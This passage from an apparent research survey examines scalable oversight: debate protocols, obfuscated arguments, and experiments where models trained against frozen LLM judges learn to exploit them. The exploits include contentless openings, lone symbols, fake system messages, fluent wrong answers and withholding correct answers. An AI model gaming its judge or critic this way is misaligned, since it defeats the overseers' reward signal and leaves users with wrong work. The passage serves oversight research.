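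### Which flaws a better critic can find

Whether a better critic would help depends on the flaw. Consider an author who claims that each of three numbers is prime.

The first number is 8,051. A critic that tries only a few divisors may miss the factor 83, but would find it by trying every prime up to 89. The second number is the product of two 15-digit primes. Trying divisors one at a time could take trillions of divisions, but a critic with a good factoring program would find the factors quickly. The third is the 600-digit number, which no known method can factor in practice.

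A critic can overlook a flaw in a proof or program that it would catch with more time or another attempt. Other flaws are beyond that critic but within reach of a stronger one. NVIDIA's olympiad critics unanimously missed a flaw in one proof, but it was possible to find, since a counterexample exposed it. Better critics can lower the false-positive rate for both kinds of flaw, but not for flaws that would take more computation to find than any feasible critic has.

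Locating the flaw may not be enough, because the judge also has to understand the objection. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. On code, logic and mathematics problems, debate helped weaker judges only if they were above a certain level of ability.

When nobody can locate a flaw, the verdict depends on whether the judge accepts or rejects the answer by default. Suppose 100 debates end with the critic insisting that there is a flaw it cannot find, and the author is right in 60 of them. Accepting all 100 answers rewards 40 wrong ones, while rejecting them all penalizes 60 correct ones. If the judge accepts by default and its verdict is the training reward, an author can earn approval by making the flaws in its wrong arguments harder to find. This would be critic exploitation,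 even though the judge made no mistake about any step it checked.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent this is to avoid recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the author must write out every step in a form that a person could check. The critic points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. For example, a person could provide the training signal for an entire legal contract after reading a small, fixed number of its sentences.

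The name refers to efficiency for both the debaters and the judge. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than working through the problem once, and it can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. That power doesn't help the opponent because the complete argument is available and the honest side can check each step.

The false claim about the 600-digit number fails this test. To show by search that N has no factors, the author would have to write out a check of around 10^300 candidates. The honest argument that N is composite takes only a few thousand multiplications, plus a proof that the primality test is valid.

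The drawback is that the author must be able to produce a complete argument that a human could check. A model may have learned from patterns in its training data to answer a question quickly, even though the shortest argument a person could follow would be too long to write. Recursive debate was meant to handle these cases. Barnes and Christiano had also noted that if debaters can write and check whole proofs, a developer could instead train a model to imitate a human checker and have it look for errors. The main advantage of doubly-efficient debate over that approach is that its guarantee rests on human judgments and requires very few of them.

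### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the recursion but no longer requires the critic to find the false subclaim. The critic (the estimator) only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The author (the prover) then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

1. The author answers the question, and the critic gives a probability for each possible answer. The author receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more the critic agrees with it.
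2. The author says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the author predicted, the author gains the difference on average and the critic loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, the author pays.
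5. The author chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and the process repeats.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the critic's new probability.

In the factoring example, the critic can say that N has no chance of being prime, that each of the 1,000 intervals is 99.9% likely to be free of factors, and that exactly one contains a factor. These statements are consistent, so the author gains nothing by comparing them and has to find an interval for which 99.9% is wrong. Suppose the judge could check any interval directly, and the author picks one and bets that its probability should be higher. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the author gains 0.001, and in the remaining case it loses 0.999, so its expected gain is 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0. The author cannot win because it does not know where the factor lies, the same ignorance that made the obfuscated argument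 work in recursive debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. *Completeness* means that an honest author can earn at least a certain positive average payoff, whatever the critic does, if it can answer all the subclaims correctly and its way of splitting the claim is stable, as defined below. *Soundness* means that for every author, there is a critic that limits the author's average payoff to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions the author answers correctly, plus a small error term. This holds even if the author splits its claims in unstable ways or into subclaims that nobody can settle. An author facing such a critic can therefore approach the payoff guaranteed to honest authors only by answering nearly all questions correctly.

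The soundness proof shows that a suitable critic exists but does not give a practical way to train one. It builds the critic by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the truth, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The resulting critic is relatively small, but it must be able to use the author's abilities in its calculations. An author with secret knowledge, such as one that chose the two primes itself, could have an advantage over a critic that lacks it.

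The bound on the critic's size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the general guarantee is useful only when authors split claims into a few parts at a time. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so individual debates can still reward wrong answers.

### Stability and the correct arguments that lose

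Stability protects an honest author from a dishonest critic. Suppose an author has a correct proof with 1,000 necessary steps. The critic says each step is 99.9% likely to be right but exactly one is wrong, so the proof certainly fails. The author knows every step is right, but whichever step it disputes, it can show only that the critic's probability was off by 0.001. The critic has rejected a correct proof with almost no penalty, using the same probabilities that an honest critic would use against the false claim about factors.

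A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. When ρ is small, small errors in the subclaims cannot have a much larger effect on the main claim. The 1,000-step proof has ρ = 1,000. If one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion fails every time.

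Arguments that draw on many separate pieces of evidence can do much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random quarter are wrong, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4.

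The protocol's rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so if a dishonest critic lies in the early rounds and tells the truth later, an honest author recovers more than it lost. But a large ρ makes training inefficient, because a developer needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal after d rounds. With ten subclaims per round, five rounds and ρ = 4, that is about 1,000 debates, compared with 100,000 for recursive debate with a critic that guesses.

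Any split into q subclaims is q-stable, because the chance that at least one of q answers is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong. A developer could therefore set ρ = q and accommodate every correct argument that the author can fully answer, but the advantage over guessing would disappear. With a lower ρ, an honest author may lose if every split it can find is too sensitive to errors in individual steps. The author needs only one stable split, so a fragile proof would not be a problem for a claim that also had plenty of independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and using debate for less exact claims.

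The definition of stability given here dates from July 2026. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. The earlier definition limited changes in a subclaim's conditional probability, given the answers to other subclaims, whereas the corrected one limits changes in its marginal probability, which ignores those answers.

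The critic's attack on the 1,000-step proof lowers each step's marginal probability of being right only from 100% to 99.9%. But given that the other 999 steps are right, the remaining step is certain to be wrong, so its conditional probability falls from 100% to zero. A rule about small conditional changes would therefore not cover this attack. The corrected rule does, so an argument now has to withstand attacks in which each subclaim is unlikely to be wrong but at least one always is.

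### Whether trained models obfuscate

Evidence about obfuscation in trained language models is thin. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. Their author and critic were small Llama models, initially with 1 billion parameters, and the claims were answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the critic to give accurate probabilities and updated the author less often, using GRPO.

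Neither model clearly improved. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, the author's average reward was mostly negative, and the author's KL divergence from the starting model barely changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not clearly improve either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the author's subclaims were barely connected to the claims they were supposed to support, and the critic gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

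Guan and Hou attribute the problem to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way reinforcement learning changes models, and argue that it is more than a lack of scale. But the experiment cannot rule out scale as the explanation, because the models had trouble even writing coherent subclaims. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation. They trained the critic on a larger model's verdicts about individual subclaims, and those verdicts would be unreliable for an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. It remains unknown whether a capable author would learn to obfuscate under this protocol, or whether training would produce a critic that could handle obfuscation.

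Other recent experiments use stronger models but do not isolate flaws that critics cannot locate. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini debated programming tasks, abstract puzzles and formal proofs before weaker judges. When best-of-n selection started to exploit the judge, more rounds of debate reduced the exploitation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a similar benefit from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. These results are encouraging for flaws that a critic can find. Researchers can use an answer key to identify arguments that reach a wrong answer, but not to determine whether any feasible critic could have located the error.

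*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a theoretical paper by Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), shows a different weakness, in which a debater can give sufficiently accurate reports and still use its choice among them to convey information unrelated to the question.

A direct test of obfuscation would need questions that the experimenters can answer but on which a wrong argument can have a flaw that neither model can locate. Questions about the product of two large primes would work, since experimenters can multiply the primes and keep them secret. These questions would show whether a trained author discovers obfuscation by itself, but a judge might learn to recognize them, as Barnes and Christiano expected. Physics problems like Barnes and Christiano's are closer to the arguments that developers want critics to check. Researchers using them would have to confirm with independent experts that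 the flaws are hard to find, then compare how often a judge accepts obfuscated arguments and correct arguments of the same length.

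## Experiments with an answer key: what authors learn from a frozen critic

Critic exploitation is easier to measure than obfuscation, at least on mathematics problems and factual questions with known answers. Researchers train an author with a frozen critic's verdicts as the only reward, often using GRPO, and periodically score a sample of the author's answers against an answer key.

In some of these experiments, the critic also sees the correct answer, or reference. Fixed rules often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, so developers ask a language model whether the author's answer matches the reference. This should be one of the easiest tasks for a critic. A *reference-free* critic sees only the question and the author's answer, so its task is closer to reviewing a proof or a paper.

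Training on a judge's verdicts can work. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a mathematics run in which the author's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Random rewards raised it by only 0.1 points, so the gain came from the judge's signal rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Answers with no content

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter author from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 30,000 questions, using a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family as the judge. The judge saw the question, the response and the reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting author jumped, despite a small KL penalty. On 5,000 new questions, the author wrote almost nothing but phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after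 them. A single two-word phrase made up 94% of its responses. The judge accepted about 90% of these phrases, even though it had the reference answer.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, each of them blank, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase in one of four languages. Averaged over five sets of questions, Meta's Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o 15%, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge 67% and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge 13%. Yet on ordinary answers the larger Qwen judge agreed more closely with human graders than the smaller one did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.88 against 0.80, so a developer who compared the two on ordinary answers would have picked the one that was far easier to exploit.

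They suggest that large judges may solve the problem themselves and then compare their own solution with the reference, ignoring the response. Some of their results fit this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, the larger Qwen judge's false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions. Having the judge reason more didn't reliably help either. Asking the 7-billion-parameter judge to reason step by step, and taking the majority of five verdicts, raised its false-positive rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%.

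Newer judges have fewer of these weaknesses, but some remain. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen models released that year on 14 kinds of contentless answer. One model accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems. The other accepted a lone symbol on 85% of problems but almost none of the other kinds.

Knowing a judge's weaknesses doesn't tell a developer which ones an author will exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a version of it fine-tuned to check mathematics answers. The fine-tuned judge did well on a fixed test, but the author learned to exploit it and training collapsed. The original often accepted answers with no content in fixed tests, yet training against it remained stable.

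### Predicting which weakness an author exploits first

Lyu and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call *exposure*. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the author writes it and the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of rewards a pattern can be expected to earn per training step at the start:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the pattern × the judge's false-positive rate on it.

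Suppose the author writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them, and that the judge accepts 61% of the time, earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A second pattern that appears in 1% of them, and that the judge accepts 90% of the time, earns about 2.3. The author should come to favor the first pattern, even though the judge is much worse at rejecting the second.

Lyu and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters as the author and gave it problems with whole-number answers. The model produced contentless answers on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted them.

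1. They submitted an example of each of the 14 patterns to the judge as the answer to 471 problems and recorded how often the judge accepted it.
2. They fine-tuned the author on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with the patterns. Each pattern took up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the author. A pattern's frequency therefore didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judge.
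3. They sampled the fine-tuned author to measure how often it produced each pattern, then calculated the exposures and recorded them.
4. They trained the author for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Every ten steps they checked 200 answers against the key. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that used it, were wrong and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks running.

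The author exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on the pattern multiplied by how often the author uses it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of the 12 runs and the highest frequency in 2. In 5 runs, it had the highest exposure without ranking first on either factor.

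Exposure has a smaller lead over the false-positive rate in predicting whether an author will exploit a pattern at all. On the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUC of 0.974, against 0.937 for the false-positive rate. So testing only the judge shows most of the danger, and sampling the author mainly helps to rank the patterns.

The two judges from *From Accuracy to Robustness* behaved much as they had before. On hard problems, the author exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in only one, although the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the contentless patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Both judges were paired with the same starting author, so the difference could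 only have come from the judges' errors.

The 12 runs are not fully independent because they started from only three versions of the author. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more, each with its own starting author and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs that exposure ranked in the opposite order from one of its two factors. The table shows one run for each pair.

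| Planted pattern | Share of starting answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that an advanced method confirms the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | First, at step 60 |
| Claim that theorems would prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Not exploited |
| Lone symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | First, at step 40 |
| Opening phrase with no solution | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Later, at step 50 |
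| Claim that theorems would prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | First, at step 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Not exploited |

Exposure correctly identified the first exploit in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in four runs, and frequency alone would have been wrong in the other two.

Exposure also predicted when exploits began. In the main runs, doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the first exploit, and each exploited pattern had been rewarded 234 to 804 times by then. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in those runs.

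These results show which weakness dominates once an author already uses several, but not that the author would have found any by itself. No exploitation appeared within 300 steps in three control runs with the most vulnerable judge and no planted patterns. Even a judge that accepted every contentless answer would have given the original author an exposure below 0.03. If the timing rule held that far outside the tested range, exploitation would take more than 10,000 steps.

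The collapse that Zhao and colleagues describe happened without any planting, so the starting conditions can arise naturally. Their author model was larger and had not been instruction-tuned, and it may have written bare openings more often from the start. They describe only one collapsed run in detail, so we can't tell from their account how common such collapses are.

### Why hard problems are riskier

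Lyu and colleagues made 12 pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair on hard problems, the other on easy problems, and everything else the same. The original author had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy problem five to seven times. In seven pairs, the author learned to exploit the judge on the hard problems. It never did so on the easy ones, where even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to spread. The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, since early in training they accepted the planted patterns 14.7% of the time on both sets.

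The difference lies in how much GRPO rewards an accepted answer. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√[7(1 − q)/(8q)].

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers early in training, which gives an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, and the advantage falls to 0.7. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the author's average answer. A pattern accepted 61% of the time is far above average on hard problems but about average on easy ones, where an honest attempt earns just as much reward.

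The two sets also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

### Patching one pattern

An obvious remedy is to train a better judge. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by another model, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of contentless responses on average, and 2.9% in the worst combination of response and question set. A similar judge trained without the fragments accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% at worst. Adding the fragments barely changed agreement with human graders, and it worked on responses that were not in the training data.

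The repaired judge does well on fixed responses, but Zhao and colleagues report no new training run against it. An author trained this way might find something else that the judge wrongly accepts.

Lyu and colleagues tested this kind of substitution by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern the judge wrongly accepted most often. This did not help, because the author had been exploiting a different pattern and exploited it again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the author had originally exploited, and the author switched to another one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

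The pattern with the highest exposure became the new winner in three of the four runs, while the pattern with the highest false-positive rate never did. In the fourth run, the highest-exposure pattern never spread, probably because the judge accepted it only slightly more often than the author's average answer (30% versus 26%).

An author may also move from one exploit to another. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern spread later and had replaced the first by step 300. Once most answers use an accepted trick, using it earns only an average reward, and the author can gain only by switching to a trick that the judge accepts even more often. A developer who stops at the first visible exploit might therefore miss the judge's most serious weakness.

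### Fluent wrong answers

Answers with no content are easy to notice because they are short and repetitive, and a simple rule can reject any response that contains no mathematical work. An answer that reaches a wrong number through plausible steps is much harder to catch.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* studied such answers on GSM8K, with Qwen3 models as authors and a reference-free judge. The experiment kept the authors from reasoning as they usually do, which held their accuracy to only 20%. During training, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy did not change. Since at most 20 of every 100 answers were right, the judge accepted at least 52 of the 80 wrong ones at the start of training and at least 74 by the end. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports rising acceptance on GSM8K while held-out accuracy stayed flat or fell.

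Other critics were not much help. Even a panel that required agreement between judges from three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and neither stronger judges nor prompts to redo the calculation solved the problem. By contrast, the gibberish and missing punctuation that Bukharin and colleagues found tended to fool one reward model and not another. Plausible wrong answers seem to exploit something that many models share. However, the author's low accuracy left much room for exploitation, and an author that solved 90% of the problems could not have produced a gap this large.

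The distinction also limits what the control runs of Lyu and colleagues can rule out. Their detectors ignored any response with real mathematical work, so a run in which they flagged little or nothing shows only that contentless answers did not spread. Fluent errors could still have increased, although the judges had the reference answer and would have caught most of them.

### Right answers that authors learn to withhold

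A critic can also fail by rejecting correct work. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied the consequences in 814 training runs. The AI authors, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. An author therefore scores higher on average by saying "I don't know" when the critic is more likely to reject its answer than accept it, even if the answer is right.

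Most of the judges were models about the same size as the authors, and they estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the main judge accepted 70% to 80% of the starting answers, including many wrong ones, and the authors trained on its judgments learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance then raised the threshold to about 0.98, where the judge accepted only 35%. It now rejected many answers that it rated as probably right, including "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had given a probability of 0.96.

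The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama had answered correctly before training. The strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. Before training, Llama had also correctly answered 187 other questions about former states' capitals, none of which appeared in training. After 120 training steps, it responded "I don't know" to 98% of those 187 questions, but still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", 94% of the withheld answers were correct, so training had changed whether Llama answered more than whether it could answer correctly.

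To check that the 12 verdicts caused the withholding, they built a grader that copied another judge's rejections except on those 12 answers, where they varied the verdicts. Llama withheld 31% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader rejected none of the 12, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all 12. When they repeated the test with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the key did, the share withheld rose from 5% to 90%.

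Training on the strict judge's verdicts lowered Llama's score on a fresh set of popular factual questions from 80.7 to 69.0. The score used the same points system, calculated with the true answers and scaled to 100. The usual statistics would not have shown where the loss was. Authors trained on the judges' verdicts withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, about the same as the 26.6 for authors whose grader had rejected right answers at random. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the problem, because the judges rejected the same kind of answer. Authors trained on that vote withheld 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had answered correctly before.

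Errors in the other direction, where a judge accepted a wrong answer, spread much less. The author usually memorized the wrong answer for that one question. Yue and Vance tested this with a grader that accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a rule with no pattern an author could learn. After training, the grader accepted about 84% of the author's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The critic's knowledge hardly carried over to new questions either. Authors trained with the answer key, or with a much stronger judge, gave only about one more correct answer per hundred new questions than authors trained on their own majority vote.

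Anything the author can recognize from the type of question or the form of its own answer does carry over to new questions. In all eight runs where the grader rewarded long answers, the author gave longer answers to those questions too. The contentless opening is an extreme case of a rewarded form. It doesn't depend on the question, so an author that has learned it can use it in any answer.

These findings depend partly on a strong KL penalty. Without it, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell from 75% to 39%, so the errors spread beyond the questions where they began.

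### From short answers to research papers

A critic that reviews a research paper has no reference answer to compare it with. The high false-positive rates on contentless answers come from judges that had one, so they are weak evidence of how often a reviewer will accept a bad paper. Recognizing a paper that consists only of a heading also doesn't require an answer key. Fluent wrong answers are a closer parallel to bad papers, but the evidence on them comes from short word problems with one checkable number at the end.

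Exposure may be more useful as a way of thinking about papers than as a formula. Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns because an AI solving mathematics problems almost never writes a lone symbol in place of a solution. An AI writing papers probably overstates its results, or describes checks that it did not run, much more often than that. If a reviewer rewards these habits even moderately, their exposure could start at a level that the mathematics runs reached only through planting. Paper scores usually have more than two levels, though, so a developer would have to measure how much each habit raises the score, which is possible only for habits that somebody has thought to look for.

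False rejections could matter just as much. A reviewer that marks down sound negative results might teach an author to stop reporting them, even while the average score and the number of papers look normal. Nobody has shown this in open-ended writing. Yue and Vance considered a second experiment on whether authors would refuse harmless requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular kinds of request, and Yue and Vance trained no model. For factual questions, they recommend giving the judge a sample of the starting author's correct answers before training and counting the rejections by kind. Doing the same for papers would require papers of each kind that experts have confirmed are sound.

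## Experiments that vary the strength of author and critic

Authors exploited some of these frozen critics within 60 training steps and others not at all. One explanation, the *gap account*, is that exploitation depends on how much stronger the author is than the critic, so a critic that works with a weak author may fail with a strong one. Developers would then have to improve their critics for as long as their authors keep improving. Another explanation, the *accuracy account*, is that exploitation depends on how well the critic separates right answers from wrong ones. In that case, developers could use one good critic to train a series of stronger authors.

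Most experiments change only the critic, so they do not show whether Goodhart effects depend on the critic's accuracy or on the author's lead over it. Gao and colleagues found that quality eroded more slowly with larger critics, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that authors exploited a weakened judge sooner. Both explanations predict these results, because weakening a critic lowers its accuracy and also widens the author's lead. A crossed design, which trains each of several authors against each of several critics, produces pairings with similar leads but critics of different accuracy. If only the lead matters, those pairings should show similar Goodhart effects.

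### Twelve pairings on word problems

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) describes a crossed experiment. Haosen Wang designed it and checked the results. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the code, ran the computations and drafted the paper.

The authors were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions to GSM8K word problems. After this fine-tuning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively, when they always chose the most likely next token. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Seven judged the smaller author and five the larger one, for 12 pairings with two to four runs each. The judges saw no reference answers, and the reward was a judge's estimated probability that the final answer was correct. Each run lasted 150 to 250 steps and used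 GRPO with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty.

For each pairing, Haosen Wang set an acceptance threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of the correct answers, then tracked the share of wrong answers it accepted (the false-positive rate). The *depth* of exploitation is the rise in that rate as a share of the largest possible rise, averaged over steps 101 to 150. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and an average of 60% over those steps, the depth is 0.5. The *onset* is the step at which the rise first reaches 30% of the largest possible rise and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows.

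The smaller author's results after 150 steps were as follows. Its accuracy before training was 0.33.

| Judge | Starting AUC | Answers accepted | Final accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
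| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

Average held-out accuracy never rose more than 0.04 above its starting value in any of the 12 pairings. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where the experiment recorded it.

Haosen Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, to check whether accuracy had stayed flat because the recipe teaches such small models nothing. The larger author gained 0.054 on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), which shows that the recipe can work and that the judges' rewards caused that author's flat accuracy. The smaller author gained 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), so its failure to improve may have had little to do with the judges. The recipe does not explain the steep falls under the weakest judges, because the smaller author ended at 0.32 with the answer key and at 0.02 with the 1-billion-parameter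 OLMo judge.

When the larger author trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of its randomly sampled training answers rose from 0.51 to a peak of 0.74, while its held-out accuracy went from 0.61 to 0.59. Most of the rise came from the author's samples converging on the answers to which it already assigned the highest probability. This also happened early in training with the answer key, so it is not a sign of exploitation, but a developer watching the training logs could mistake it for learning.

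The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluently written. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger author correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, then gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the most accurate in the experiment, accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1. Claude sorted 220 accepted wrong answers by their first error and found a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Arithmetic slips were no more common among the answers accepted by weaker judges. Accepted wrong answers were also no longer than rejected ones, apart from a negligible difference with one judge, so outright padding does not explain why they were accepted.

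### What the pairings say about the two accounts

Authors exploited more accurate judges less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between depth and the judge's starting AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). To test the gap account, Haosen Wang defined the judge's lead as the log-odds of its AUC minus the log-odds of the author's starting accuracy. The correlation between depth and this lead was −0.30 (interval −0.80 to 0.34).

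Two comparisons, which he specified before running the 3-billion-parameter judge, go directly against the gap account. Each compares a small author whose judge has a large lead over it with a larger author whose judge has a smaller lead. All four judges are Qwen2.5 models.

| | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Onset (steps) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B author, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 |
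| 1.5B author, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B author, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B author, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 |

Under the gap account, a judge with a larger lead over the author should withstand exploitation for at least as long as one with a smaller lead. In both comparisons, however, the author exploited the judge with the larger lead sooner and to a greater extent. In the first comparison, exploitation began 2.6 times sooner in training steps and 2.3 times sooner in KL divergence.

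This still does not establish the accuracy account. For any one author, the lead is the log-odds of the AUC minus a constant, so ranking that author's judges by lead or by AUC gives the same order. Only a comparison across authors could therefore separate the accounts, and there are just two authors. The difference between the two depth correlations is −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, and Haosen Wang concludes that 12 pairings cannot formally separate the accounts.

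Four judges graded both authors, and some of the results fit neither account. Each judge had a lower AUC on the larger author's answers and a shorter lead over that author, so under both accounts the larger author should have exploited the judge sooner. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger author instead took longer, 23 steps against 17. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, it reached a depth of 0.5 much sooner, but the two authors did not clearly differ at 0.3. The larger author may have been slower with the 3-billion-parameter judge because it solves more problems. Lyu and colleagues found that exploits spread less easily when honest answers already earn the reward.

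AUC is also a poor guide across model families. Only one judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, was smaller than its author. Its AUC on that author's answers was almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge's (both about 0.70), but exploitation began at step 18 instead of step 34 and went deeper. The small judge solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, nearly as many as the author, so this pairing barely tests what happens when the author is more capable than its judge. Exploitation followed much the same course as with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which gives no sign that a gap between author and judge has an effect. However, exploitation of both judges was so close to complete that there was hardly any room for a difference in depth.

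These results all come from one set of easy problems, very small models, and judges that answered without reasoning first. The paper also cites work by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov on a very different task, creative writing, with authors and critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The critic's size mattered most in that work, which supports the same conclusion, though a conference rejected the submission.

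### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. They borrow the Elo ratings used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

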